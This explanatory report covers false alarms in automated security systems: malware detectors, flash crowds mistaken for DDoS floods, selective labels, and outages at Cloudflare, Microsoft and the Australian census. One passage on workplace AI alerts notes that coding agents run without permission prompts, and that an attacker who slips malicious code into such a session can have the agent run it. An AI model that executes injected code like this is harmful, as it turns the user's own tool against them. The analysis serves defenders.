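That system had a different weakness, because it gave less weight to any signal that occurred often. One of its useful signals was a program running on a machine for the first time. When Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day to the simulation, the system's recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. New software can therefore hide attacks as well as cause false alarms.

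Large language models have a similar problem, even though nobody trains them on the company's traffic. They can identify which actions sound suspicious, but not how often harmless software performs them. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) describe a harmless file that Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled as malware, partly because it changed the machine's internet proxy settings. They turned that reason into a detection rule and ran it on 7,006 harmless files. It matched 158 (2.3%), which is far too many false alarms when almost every file is harmless.

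### An unfamiliar build tool

Canale also tested a malware detector on real files, to see what happens when harmless software comes from an unfamiliar source. From a collection of 184,103 Windows programs, Canale excluded one harmless family from training. It consisted of 3,634 files built with Microsoft's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. The detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. It sent any file that scored above 0.5 to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the file and records what it does.

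MalConv sent 0.09% of harmless files from familiar build tools to the sandbox, but 29.9% of those from the unseen tool. For 3,634 files, that is nearly 1,100 instead of about three. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because 18% of the unseen tool's harmless files scored above 0.999. Any threshold strict enough to keep false positives on those files to 1% caught no malware.

A second model, which used structural features of the files instead of their raw bytes, still caught 99.2% of the malware. Canale concludes that MalConv had learned to recognise build tools as much as malicious code. That shortcut worked almost perfectly in training. Programs from Microsoft's compiler had always been harmless, but the model had no examples of them, so the shift was in the inputs.

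The 29.9% shows that a near-perfect test result is little evidence of how a detector will perform on software from outside the test collection. It isn't an estimate for commercial products, because a vendor is unlikely to train a Windows detector without files from Microsoft's own compiler. Using structural features doesn't reliably prevent this problem either. When Canale trained a model on the file headers of Mac programs, 65% of the malware but none of the harmless programs were "universal" files, which contain versions for two kinds of processor. The model learned that difference, but in the newest two weeks of data only 17% of the malware was universal, and the model's ability to rank malware above harmless files fell from near perfect to little better than chance.

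### Alerts from workplace AI tools

Rules that people write go out of date in the same way, for example when employees start using AI tools at work. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts for the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, came from AI-related activity, and these rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer judged 94.1% of the AI-related alerts to be noise, 5.8% to be risky behaviour without an attack, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, to be real attacks.

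Most of the noise comes from coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on a developer's machine. They open command shells, read stored credentials and download packages, as an intruder often does early in an attack. Even the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application triggered an alert titled "Ransomware Operations detected". Fishbein notes that suspicious activity without the user's knowledge used to be a strong sign that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now the same activity may come from the user's coding agent doing routine work. This change in what the activity indicates is called concept shift, and a detector built before such agents existed will overestimate the danger.

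Intezer, the vendor, counted these figures itself and also decided which alerts were noise, so the 94.1% would include any attack it misjudged. Fishbein describes the 685% as growth in the share of all alerts in one place and as growth in volume in another. The difference matters because Intezer added customers during the period, which would raise the volume even if each company's alerts had stayed the same. An increase is still plausible, and its cause is easy to verify from the individual alerts.

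Exempting coding agents from detection would remove most of this noise, but also the useful alerts. Many developers run their agents with permission prompts switched off, so the agents act without approval. Fishbein found that these sessions were the largest single source of false positives. They were also the main real risk, because an attacker who slips malicious code into one can have the agent run it, as happened in a publicly documented attack.

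### Missing labels for blocked traffic

If a company allows a login, it may later learn that the login was an attack if the account's owner reports a theft or investigators trace an intrusion back to it. If the company blocks the login, nobody sees what the person would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies cases like this, where outcomes are visible only for accepted cases. One of its examples is bail, where a court has to release a defendant to learn whether they reoffend.

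In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, the detector blocked 99 of the 100 malicious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. If engineers train the next model only on the sessions that got through, the detector's success makes attacks look too rare, at about one in a million sessions instead of the real rate of one in 10,000. If they instead record every blocked session as an attack, about 91% of those labels are wrong, and the next model learns to block the same employees again.

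Accuracy computed only from observed outcomes can also overstate how well a system performs, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). In the example, the calculation includes the one visible mistake among the sessions the detector allowed but omits the 1,000 wrong blocks.

Labels that software attaches during an incident may not identify attackers. When the AWS protection detects a flood, it marks every request to the affected service with an "event-detected" label, and AWS states that legitimate and attack traffic both receive it. The label records only that an event was under way, so a model trained to treat every labeled request as an attack would learn to classify ordinary customers as hostile.

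Closed alerts leave a similar gap. In *Alert fatigue is costing you*, also published by Intezer, Schonberg (2026) reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity alerts, which SOCs seldom investigate. If a SOC's records list those alerts as harmless, a triage model trained on those records will learn to close similar alerts.

The payments company Stripe had this problem in fraud detection. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains that Stripe's models change outcomes by blocking payments, so later models learn from altered data. In his example, Stripe trains a first model, starts blocking payments with it, and then trains a second model on the resulting data. The second model looked worse in validation and did even worse in production, according to the slides on SamBuz. The data was also older because cardholders may take weeks or months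 to dispute a payment, so Stripe left a 60-day buffer for the labels to arrive, according to InfoQ's transcript of the talk.

To fix this, Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments it would normally block. Each one represents 20 flagged payments, so 4,000 frauds in the sample imply about 80,000 among all flagged payments. The sample provides an unbiased estimate of the model's precision and unbiased examples for training the next model.

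The method works poorly for network security because one intruder can shut down a company, whereas a fraudulent payment usually costs no more than its value plus some fees. In the million-session example, a 5% sample would admit about five attackers a day along with 50 employees. Analysts could instead investigate a random sample of blocks, but each log would contain evidence only from before the block.

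Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, analyses such random audits for fraud teams. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee the current error rate of an automatic action unless the team assumes some limit on how fast that rate can change. A team that runs too few audits waits a long time for enough evidence to automate anything, but running too many uses up the analyst time that automation was meant to save.

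## Why is a surge of real users mistaken for an attack?

Both attackers and real customers can overwhelm a website. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, or flood attack, someone directs many machines to send a site so many requests that real visitors can't get through. A flash crowd of real visitors can have the same effect, perhaps after a news report or at the start of a sale. Either can triple a site's traffic within minutes, and a baseline from ordinary weeks may include neither. A system that blocks traffic above that baseline will turn customers away during a flash crowd.

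### How crowds differ from floods

*Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) compared server logs from surges of real users with logs from attacks. One surge came from viewers of a television show with a play-along website, which received 71% of its day's requests in 100 minutes. The other came from people following the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. Most of the attack logs recorded Code Red, a program that spread from server to server in 2001 and disabled Microsoft web servers. Two others recorded attempts to guess passwords.

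Total traffic rose in both kinds of event, so it could not separate them. Other measurements could:

| | Crowds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of networks that had visited the site before | 43% and 83% | 0% to 14% (Code Red) |
| Requests from each visitor | Fall as the site slows down | Stay at a steady rate |
| Spread across networks | Concentrated in a few large networks | Scattered across many networks (Code Red) |
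| Files requested | A few very popular files and many others | Usually one to three files |

The first row counts networks rather than individual visitors because most visitors were new in every event. A popular site has usually had at least one earlier visitor from each large internet provider, while an attacker uses whatever machines were easy to infect, regardless of their network. The second row differs because people wait for a page to load before they click again, so they send requests more slowly when the site is slow, while an attack program sends them on a schedule that doesn't depend on the site's speed.

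Jung and colleagues propose that an overloaded server use these two differences to choose which requests to drop. They acknowledge that this is unfair to people on small networks, because those networks are less likely to have sent the site a visitor before. In the television show's crowd, 57% of the networks were new to the site. The share of requests at risk of being dropped was probably smaller, since a tenth of the networks sent 60% of the requests.

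The evidence about attackers' networks is thin. It comes from four sites that received between 28 and 192 Code Red requests, one from each infected machine, which is too few to call a flood. Thousands of infected home computers under an attacker's control might well be on the same networks as the site's customers. Two crowds are also a small sample to generalise from. *Going Viral* (Wendell and Freedman, 2011) later examined thousands of crowds on one content distribution network, a set of servers that store copies of other sites' pages, and noted that earlier work offered only a few isolated examples.

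### From a volume limit to a dozen features

*Training a million models per day to save customers of all sizes* (2024) describes how Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites, tried to detect attacks using more than traffic volume. The simplest model is an alarm like the one in the quiet-month example, which goes off when traffic rises a chosen number of standard deviations (the z-score) above average. This works if traffic stays roughly level all day, but it rarely does.

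Suppose a meal-delivery site gets 200 requests a minute during the 12 hours of night and 1,800 during the other 12. Its average is 1,000 and its standard deviation is 800, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 3,400. At night, an attacker could send 16 times the usual traffic without triggering it. Cloudflare points out that many sites also run fewer servers at night to save money, so a small attack does the most damage when the alarm is least likely to catch it. During a Black Friday sale, the same alarm may flag real shoppers as attackers.

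A forecasting model can learn the daily cycle by assuming that today will resemble yesterday, or that this Monday will resemble last Monday. Cloudflare rejected this approach for three reasons. The model needs a few weeks of data to learn a weekly pattern and several years to learn an annual one such as Black Friday, so a new customer would wait years for full protection. Some forecasting models also need retraining every 10 to 20 minutes. Finally, many harmless surges have no precedent, such as a million visitors from a link on Reddit, and Cloudflare considers this problem the hardest to overcome.

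Cloudflare therefore looked for measurements that stay steady when a site gets busier. Its example is the share of visitors using each major browser, which shouldn't change much when more people arrive. It found about a dozen measurements that follow a bell curve in normal traffic, have little or no correlation with volume, and move outside their usual range during attacks.

The model combines the features into one number, the Mahalanobis distance:

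D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of current measurements and μ is the list of their averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature normally varies and which features move together. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. With a single feature, D is the size of the z-score. With several features, the formula puts them on the same scale and avoids counting the same change twice when two features usually move together.

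A cutoff that rarely flags normal traffic when applied to one feature can flag most of it when applied to twelve, because small deviations add up. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, a single feature is more than three standard deviations from its average only 0.3% of the time, but with twelve features the combined distance D exceeds 3 about 70% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 6 reduces false alarms to about one in 3,000 normal intervals.

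Cloudflare trains each model on four weeks of data in five-minute intervals, about 8,000 rows for each site, and retrains it daily. One false alarm in 3,000 intervals would mean about one every ten days for each site, or nearly 100,000 a day across a million sites. Cloudflare can tolerate false alarms because this system doesn't block traffic. It looks for attacks that the company's defences missed, so that the company can study them and tune a separate system, which drops traffic that matches the fingerprints of attacks. Cloudflare gives no false-positive rate for the anomaly models, so their use is little evidence that such a model could safely block traffic by itself.

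### A sale, an attack and an advertisement

Imagine a shop whose website gets 1,000 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 100. Chrome accounts for 60% of the requests and Safari for 25%, and each share has a standard deviation of two percentage points. When one share rises the other tends to fall, with a correlation of −0.5. For two features, the formula becomes:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

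where z₁ and z₂ are the two z-scores and ρ is the correlation. A cutoff of 4 would flag about one normal interval in 3,000. Four events then triple the shop's traffic:

| Event | Chrome share | Safari share | z-score for volume | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sale brings more of the usual customers | 61% | 24% | 20 | 0.6 |
| An attacker adds 2,000 requests a minute, all labelled as Chrome | 87% | 8% | 20 | 13.5 |
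| An advertisement in an iPhone game adds 2,000 a minute, all from Safari | 20% | 75% | 20 | 26.5 |
| An attacker adds 2,000 a minute that copy the usual browser mix | 60% | 25% | 20 | 0 |

The volume model treats all four alike. The browser model correctly passes the sale and catches the first attack, but it also flags the advertisement. It rates the advertisement as nearly twice as abnormal as the attack because the distance only measures how unusual the mix of visitors is. The second attacker gets through by using browser labels that match the site's normal visitors, which is easy because the program making a request writes its own label.

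Adding features that look normal wouldn't stop the advertisement's traffic from being flagged. D is never smaller than the largest single z-score among the features, so eleven normal values can't offset one extreme one. It would be better to add a different kind of evidence, such as whether visitors slow down when the site does, or whether they buy anything. An attacker can imitate the slowdown, but would have to spend money to imitate the purchases.

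### Learning periods in current products

Cloudflare's customer product, which can block traffic, uses simpler profiles than the company's research models do. *Adaptive DDoS Protection* describes a profile built from the highest traffic rates on each of the past seven days and recalculated daily. Each profile covers one characteristic, such as the visitor's country, and Cloudflare discards the top 5% of rates so that outliers don't distort it. On the morning of a yearly sale, a seven-day profile contains only the previous week's traffic. Google Cloud and AWS can build their first baselines over even shorter periods, with a minimum of one hour for Google Cloud and a maximum of 15 minutes for AWS.

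Cloudflare's *Get started* warns that automatic action against legitimate traffic can cause outages, and tells customers how to make the rules less sensitive. Cloudflare's guidance on web traffic advises anyone expecting a large legitimate surge to consider adjusting the settings first. This is good advice for a planned sale, provided that the marketing department tells whoever manages the settings, but it can't help with surges nobody expects, such as those caused by a celebrity's death or a link on Reddit.

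Google Cloud's equivalent looks for how new traffic differs from old. The *Adaptive Protection overview* gives the example of an address listed as the referring page in 60% of suspected attack requests, compared with 1% of normal requests. The system then suggests a rule to block requests with that address and estimates how much of the site's baseline traffic the rule would block. Google strongly recommends running a new rule in preview mode first, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it. Customers can also report mistaken detections, which Google uses to train its models.

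Customers can let the system apply its rules automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Automatically deploy Adaptive Protection suggested rules*, the default settings require a confidence score above 0.5, a service load above 0.8, and an estimated effect on less than 1% of baseline traffic.

The last condition protects regular visitors but does little for new ones. Suppose everyone who taps the iPhone advertisement arrives at a new campaign page, which receives two thirds of the shop's current requests but received none of its baseline requests. A rule that blocks the page would block every new visitor, yet its estimated effect on baseline traffic would be zero. If the surge also passed the load and confidence tests, the system could apply the rule. The shop can reduce the harm by choosing a milder action, such as a check that the visitor is human or a rate limit.

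Testing can also overlook surges. Nokia's *Stopping DDoS is easy* recounts a Microsoft 365 outage in which the defence blocked a significant share of legitimate traffic along with the attack. Nokia, which sells a competing defence, says it releases a new rule only after running it against recorded attacks and samples of "peacetime" traffic. Those tests should catch a rule that blocks customers on an ordinary day, but they can miss one that blocks customers during a surge unless the testers also replay a past surge.

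### Google News, the Australian census and the FCC

People often cite three well-known incidents as examples of crowds mistaken for attacks. Software made the mistake in only one of them.

iTnews' *Google mistook MJ searches for net attack* quotes a Google director's account of what happened after Michael Jackson died on 25 June 2009. Searches began to rise at about 2 p.m. Pacific time, had soared by 3 p.m., and levelled off at about 8 p.m. For about 25 minutes, some people who searched Google News saw an error page before they could reach the articles. According to the error message, which SmartCompany reported, their query resembled "automated requests from a computer virus or spyware application". They were then asked to type something in.

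This automatic response wrongly blocked a real crowd, though the block was mild because a person could get past the page by answering it. The error pages stopped hours before the surge ended, so Google didn't have to wait for the crowd to leave before letting people through. Google's account doesn't mention any employee misreading the traffic.

The Australian census failure of 9 August 2016 was different because the attack was real. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had asked millions of households to fill in an online form, hosted by IBM, on the same night. By 7 p.m. the site was handling 7,167 forms a minute, in line with the bureau's forecast. Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census* describes a small flood attack that began at 7:28 p.m. and made the site unavailable within five minutes. IBM's main defence was to have internet providers block all foreign traffic during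 an attack, but some of the flood got past it. IBM then restarted its routers, the devices that connect the site to the internet, and one lost its settings.

Meanwhile, a dashboard showed a spike in data leaving the system. The software was supposed to measure traffic every 60 seconds. Under attack it reported at irregular intervals, but the dashboard still treated each report as one minute's worth, so five minutes of data would look like a fivefold surge. IBM staff concluded from this false alarm that someone might be stealing census data, and IBM shut off access to the site. IBM had the site working again about three hours later, but the bureau kept it closed. The minister responsible confirmed the next day, in a transcript published by the Australian Treasury (2016), that the shutdown was the bureau's decision.

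The census does provide evidence about automatic blocking, from a product IBM turned down. Nextgen, one of the two internet providers connecting the site, had offered a defence that needed four weeks to learn normal traffic. IBM objected that it didn't have four weeks, that traffic before census night looks nothing like traffic on the night, and that the product might mistake the peak for an attack. IBM said Nextgen shared this last concern. Training on those weeks would have been a severe case of quiet-period bias. The Parliament's committee was sceptical of IBM's reasoning because IBM adopted Nextgen's product once the census reopened. IBM replied that the threat had changed, since attackers now knew how it defended the site. IBM's technical objection was still sound for census night, even if blocking foreign traffic was a poor substitute for the product.

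In the third case, people mistook a surge of real users for an attack. On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to send comments on internet regulation to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Within minutes, traffic to its site rose by 3,116%, according to a 5NEWS report on the inspector general's findings. The comment system stopped responding to many users. The next day the FCC published a statement by its chief information officer, David Bray, blaming "deliberate attempts by external actors" to flood the system.

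The FCC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) concluded that the likely causes were a flash crowd and extra traffic from flaws in the system's design. It found that the claim of an attack lacked substantive analysis and contradicted the agency's own expert on the comment system. Federal Times' *TV host, not hackers, initiated FCC system malfunction* (2018) reports that the spikes matched the broadcast and later social media posts, which also pointed to a crowd. FCC managers had known that the programme was considering the topic but hadn't told the IT staff.

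The investigators couldn't rule out every attack. They found a small amount of anomalous activity, but far too little to have slowed the system noticeably, according to their full report, quoted in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*. A statement on Bray's behalf said the investigators had never contacted him. *Information Security* (2020), from the US government's audit office (GAO), adds that an FCC assessment in July 2017 found the agency lacked the information and tools to determine whether anyone had acted maliciously.

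GAO's figures support the simpler explanation. The system became unstable at 500 simulated users when the FCC tested it in June 2017. After improvements, it accepted at least 1.4 million comments in one day in July, compared with a peak of about 249,000 during the May failure. Neither investigation attributes the failure to automatic blocking, but the design flaws suggest how a detector could have mistaken real users for an attack, as Bray did. If a badly designed page sends many more requests than it needs, a high number of requests per visitor becomes a less reliable sign of an attack, because real visitors generate many requests too.

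### Backups, month-end jobs and failovers

The backups and month-end jobs that cause false alarms can also lead software to isolate a server. A nightly backup copies a large part of a company's data from many machines to one place, much as a thief would. If it also compresses or encrypts the files, it can resemble ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. A month-end job may use one account to open thousands of records that the account hasn't used for weeks.

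A failover is even harder to tell from an attack, because the standby server's history doesn't show what traffic to expect once it takes over. Suppose the standby normally handles 20 connections a minute, with a standard deviation of 5, and most of them are checks that it is still running. When the main server fails, the standby starts receiving 2,000 connections a minute, which is 396 standard deviations above its average. The kind of traffic changes too, so features such as Cloudflare's would also look abnormal. If software then isolates the standby, the failure can spread to other systems.

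Engineers can avoid this error by modelling the two servers together. Their combined traffic is about 2,020 connections a minute both before and after the failover, whereas an intruder copying data would usually add to the total. For scheduled jobs, the software can check whether a backup was due before it acts. But an intruder could use a blanket exemption during the backup to copy data unnoticed, so the exemption should cover only the expected accounts and destinations.

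The Australian census may include an example of this confusion. Besides the dashboard error, the Parliament's report mentions a suggestion that the outgoing data was performance logs that IBM's own system was sending to a data centre abroad. If so, a routine internal transfer led staff to suspect theft during an attack, when they were least able to check it calmly.

### When to lift a block

A wrong block costs more the longer it lasts, so the rule for ending a block partly determines when it is worth starting one. Suppose blocking real customers costs a shop $500 a minute, and blocking a real attack avoids a $20,000 loss. If the block lasts 25 minutes, as the error pages at Google News did, a mistake costs $12,500, and blocking is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 38%. If it lasts two hours, a mistake costs $60,000 and the threshold rises to 75%. A shorter block can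 therefore be justified by weaker evidence, as long as the attack doesn't resume when the block ends.

By default, Google Cloud's automatic rule acts for two hours against a visitor it identified as an attacker. It then stops, though it continues to check new requests. A customer wrongly blocked at the start of a one-hour sale would stay blocked until an hour after the sale ended.

Software that lifts a block when traffic returns to normal, instead of after a fixed time, may lift it too early or too late, depending on which requests it counts. For example, blocking might start above 2,000 requests a minute, and a surge might bring traffic to 3,000. If the software counts only the requests it lets through, the count drops to 1,000 as soon as it blocks the newcomers. It then lifts the block, the crowd returns, and the cycle repeats. If it also counts the requests it rejects, the block lasts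 as long as the customers keep trying.

A common remedy for rapid switching is to set the stopping level well below the starting level. Jung and colleagues did this in a simulated system for sharing a crowd's load among servers. A server added helpers at 50 requests a second and released them at 25. The gap does little harm there, because an unnecessary helper only ties up some spare capacity. In a system that blocks visitors, the same gap prolongs every wrong block. If blocking starts at 2,000 requests a minute and stops at 1,000, a crowd whose traffic falls from 3,000 to 1,500 is still blocked, although 1,500 would not have triggered the block.

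Traffic is even less useful for deciding when to reconnect an isolated server, because isolation stops the server's normal traffic. Someone has to check the machine for evidence of an intrusion, or confirm that a backup or failover caused the alert.

The census shows that the conditions for reopening a site can prolong an outage considerably. The site was closed for more than 40 hours. Shortly after 3 a.m., about seven hours in, the bureau was satisfied that no data had been stolen. It spent most of the other 35 hours making sure that a backup router worked and that the site could withstand another flood. The prime minister's cyber security adviser supported the delay, saying that the only thing worse than the shutdown would have been to reopen and fail again. That argument is reasonable, but the bureau and IBM could have tested both the router and the site's ability to withstand a flood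 before census night.

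## How does one wrong decision become an outage?

Software that makes a wrong block will usually make the same mistake again, because nothing in it has changed. The number of mistakes then depends on how fast it works and how long it runs:

wrong actions = decisions per minute × share of them that are wrong × minutes until someone stops the system

Suppose software makes 200 blocks a minute, 5% of them are wrong, and someone notices and stops it after 30 minutes. By then it has made 6,000 blocks, 300 of them wrong. If each wrong block takes ten minutes to undo, the cleanup takes 50 staff hours. Five people could finish in ten hours, and the wrong blocks would stay in place for an average of about five hours after the cleanup began. An analyst with the same error rate who spent ten minutes on each decision would have made only three decisions in that half-hour, most likely all correct.

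The 50-hour estimate holds only if staff already know which blocks to undo. If checking each block takes one minute, finding the 300 mistakes among the 6,000 blocks takes another 100 hours. Lifting every block at once avoids that work but lets the attackers back in.

Precision is the share of blocks that are correct, so a precise system can still do more damage than an imprecise one if it blocks far more often. The detector in the earlier million-session example was right in only 9% of its blocks, but it made only about 1,100 blocks a day, so it would wrongly block about 21 sessions in half an hour. The system here is right in 95% of its blocks but makes 300 wrong ones in the same time.

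### Errors with a common cause

The model assumes that the share of wrong decisions stays steady. That is reasonable when the mistakes have separate causes, such as one employee's holiday and another's new laptop, but a single bad input can make every decision wrong for a while. A system with an average precision of 95% might be wrong in 5% of its blocks every day, or it might be perfect for 19 days and wrong in every block on the twentieth. Half an hour on that day would produce 6,000 wrong blocks instead of 300. Microsoft's 99% precision for Defender's containment actions is also an average, so it alone can't rule out a very bad day.

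Security vendors run the same models and rules for thousands of customers, which makes it more likely that a single fault will cause many failures at once. One faulty update can lock out a hospital and a law firm in the same minute, so the rule for deciding when to block has to count the losses of all affected customers together.

One advantage of sharing a vendor is that such a failure is easier to recognize. A company that sees six of its accounts flagged can't easily tell a theft from a false alarm. If hundreds of companies see the same thing on the same morning, a fault at the vendor is the more likely explanation, and the vendor can often fix it once for everyone.

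### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

Over the Easter weekend of 2025, Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, locked people at many organisations out of their accounts. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reproduces the explanation that Microsoft's support staff gave customers. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens, which keep people logged in without re-entering their password. It normally logs only metadata about these tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. Invalidating the tokens "inadvertently generated alerts" in Entra ID Protection that the users' credentials might have leaked. The alerts raised the users' risk level, and the automatic login rules then blocked them.

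There was little sign that the affected users' credentials had been stolen. One administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) had about half a dozen blocked users whose risk had gone "from zero to high", though they all used multi-factor authentication and had no risky logins. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that the lockouts also hit people who log in without a password and so had none to leak.

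Administrators disagreed with Microsoft's explanation, or at least thought it incomplete. Many blamed MACE Credential Revocation, a new Microsoft application that distributes notices about leaked credentials and had appeared in their systems just before the lockouts. In the logs that Office 365 for IT Pros published, the application arrived shortly after 5 a.m. on 19 April and revoked the author's tokens within about a minute. Microsoft's statement doesn't mention the application, and it dates the alerts to between 4 and 9 a.m. on 20 April, a day later. The time of day matches the logs, so Microsoft may have written the wrong date. Microsoft also gave some customers other explanations, including a regional outage that nobody had logged.

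The two accounts may be compatible. Those logs show the application revoking tokens, and Microsoft says it revoked tokens to protect customers. Microsoft could have used the new application for the clean-up and triggered the false alerts as a side effect. That would explain the timing, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it. A spokesperson told TechRadar only that the company had generated the alerts inadvertently and had notified the affected customers.

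Under either explanation, Microsoft's own service falsely reported leaked credentials, and the rules responded as their owners had intended. There is no evidence that a model misjudged anyone's login. Because the error was in the input, customers could not have prevented it by tuning a threshold.

Users could get back in by resetting their passwords, and administrators could mark their accounts as safe. Petri advises administrators to check when each account's risk last changed and clear only the accounts that this incident affected. Clearing the whole list would be faster, but it could clear an account that really was stolen.

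### Legitimate mail in quarantine

In several incidents, filters in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, caught legitimate messages for days. Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model in two of them, covered in TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* and BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). In a third, it blamed an updated rule for checking web addresses, according to its service notice *EX1227432* (2026).

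| Incident | Legitimate mail caught | How long it lasted | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Messages with links to Adobe | 50 hours | The model |
| April to May 2025 | Messages from Gmail accounts | About six days | The model |
| February 2026 | Messages that a web-address rule took for phishing | Seven and a half days | The rule |

Microsoft said the Adobe messages resembled mail used in spam attacks. The resemblance may well have been real, because criminals often send links to trusted services. A model that scores messages by similarity will then have trouble telling legitimate mail from spam. In the Gmail case, Microsoft fixed the problem by reverting to the previous version of the model, which suggests that an update had introduced the error.

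These incidents lasted far longer than the half-hour in the example. The February one lasted about 363 times as long, so a filter making wrong decisions 363 times more slowly would have made just as many by the end. Few people complain about a missing message they didn't know to expect, so a bad mail filter can go unnoticed for longer than a bad login rule.

The Adobe incident also led users to expose sensitive documents, a harm that a count of wrong blocks would not include. When Defender mistakenly flagged links to personal documents in Adobe's cloud as malicious, users submitted the files to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files in a sandbox and by default lets others see the results. According to ANY.RUN, they uploaded more than a thousand files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies. The service made those analyses private to stop the leak.

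### Retries and overloaded servers

A wrong block can also create the traffic that seems to justify it. Suppose a website normally receives 1,000 requests a minute and its alarm goes off at 1,400. A faulty rule starts blocking 30% of visitors, and each blocked visitor's app tries again three times. The 300 blocked requests become 1,200. Together with the 700 that aren't blocked, they bring the total to 1,900, well above the alarm, although there are no new visitors. If the software responds by blocking 60% of visitors, the total rises to 2,800.

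Retries also make real users harder to recognise, because an app that retries every few seconds keeps the same pace when the site slows down, while a person slows down too. A mail program that keeps submitting an old password after a lockout can look like someone guessing passwords.

Isolation has a different side effect, because the isolated server's work has to go somewhere. If a group of N servers shares the load equally and software isolates k of them, the load on each of the others becomes:

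new load = old load × N ÷ (N − k)

If ten servers are each running at 70% of capacity and two are lost, the other eight can carry the load at 87.5% each. Losing three puts the remaining seven at 100%, and any further loss overloads them all. The group can lose only as much capacity as it had spare, which here is 30%.

Wrong isolations may trigger more isolations before the remaining servers are overloaded. Suppose ten servers each normally run at 70% load, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and the software isolates any server more than four standard deviations above normal, which means above 86%. One wrong isolation raises the load on the others to 78%, which is within the limit. A second raises it to 87.5%, so the software wrongly isolates the eight remaining servers too, and none are left in service.

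Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 shows what can happen when a service loses capacity, although no security software isolated any servers. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden defect in Windows made some of the gateway servers for Exchange Online stop responding under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. As servers became unavailable, the service automatically redistributed their traffic. In Kelly (2026), *Microsoft 365 outage*, a Microsoft executive blames a "lock contention", in which tasks queue for the same resource until the machine can't respond. Extra traffic makes that queue longer, so moving work away from a frozen server can help freeze the next one.

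Microsoft says the same three conditions would normally have been harmless. Automatic isolation could likewise work well in a company's test on a quiet afternoon, then fail at the daily peak with two servers down for maintenance.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, websites that use Cloudflare began to show error pages. In an account published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the problem to its bot detection, in which a machine-learning model scores every request by how likely it is that a program sent it. Customers write rules that block requests based on this score.

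The model needs a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new attacks. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. After the change, the query that builds the file returned many of the features more than once, because it didn't specify which part of the database to read. The model normally used about 60 features. The software had reserved memory for 200, and the new file exceeded that limit.

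What happened next depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests on to websites, a customer was using:

- The new version crashed when it read the file, and visitors got an error page.
- The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people. Customers who didn't use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

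Only the second failure produced wrong blocks in the sense used here. In both failures, the model behaved as usual, but its input was wrong and the software handled it badly. Customers on the old version had written sensible rules, but those rules could not distinguish a missing score from one that meant "this is certainly a bot". Rules need a default for missing scores, and whoever picks it decides whether a fault will block customers or admit bots.

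Measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), an outside network-monitoring service, support the first part of this account. The service found that connections to Cloudflare were working and that the errors occurred when bot detection tried to evaluate a request.

Cloudflare's timeline shows that customers first saw errors at 11:28 and an automated test detected them at 11:31. Engineers didn't stop the bad file until 14:24, and most traffic recovered at 14:30. In the speed model, the nearly three hours it took to stop the error matter far more than the three minutes it took to notice it.

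The delay was partly because the symptoms resembled an attack. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine ran the query. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. Staff had recently dealt with a series of very large flood attacks, and some suspected another. The team first tried measures such as limiting accounts and redirecting traffic, which could not repair a bad file.

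Other services failed because they depended on the proxy. One was Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, which is also part of the login page for the customer control panel. Customers who weren't already logged in probably couldn't switch off a rule that was blocking real visitors. Cloudflare's software also automatically adds debugging information to unexpected errors, and with so many errors this used enough processing power to slow down the traffic that still worked.

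After Cloudflare repaired the original fault, a backlog of login attempts and retries began to overwhelm the control panel at 14:40 and continued to do so for another 50 minutes. Cloudflare had to add capacity before people could log in normally.

### GitHub's leftover rules

A wrong block can also last because nobody remembers that the rule exists. Some users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had been getting "too many requests" errors after only a handful of clicks. In January 2026, GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* traced the errors to rules that engineers had added during past attacks and left in place.

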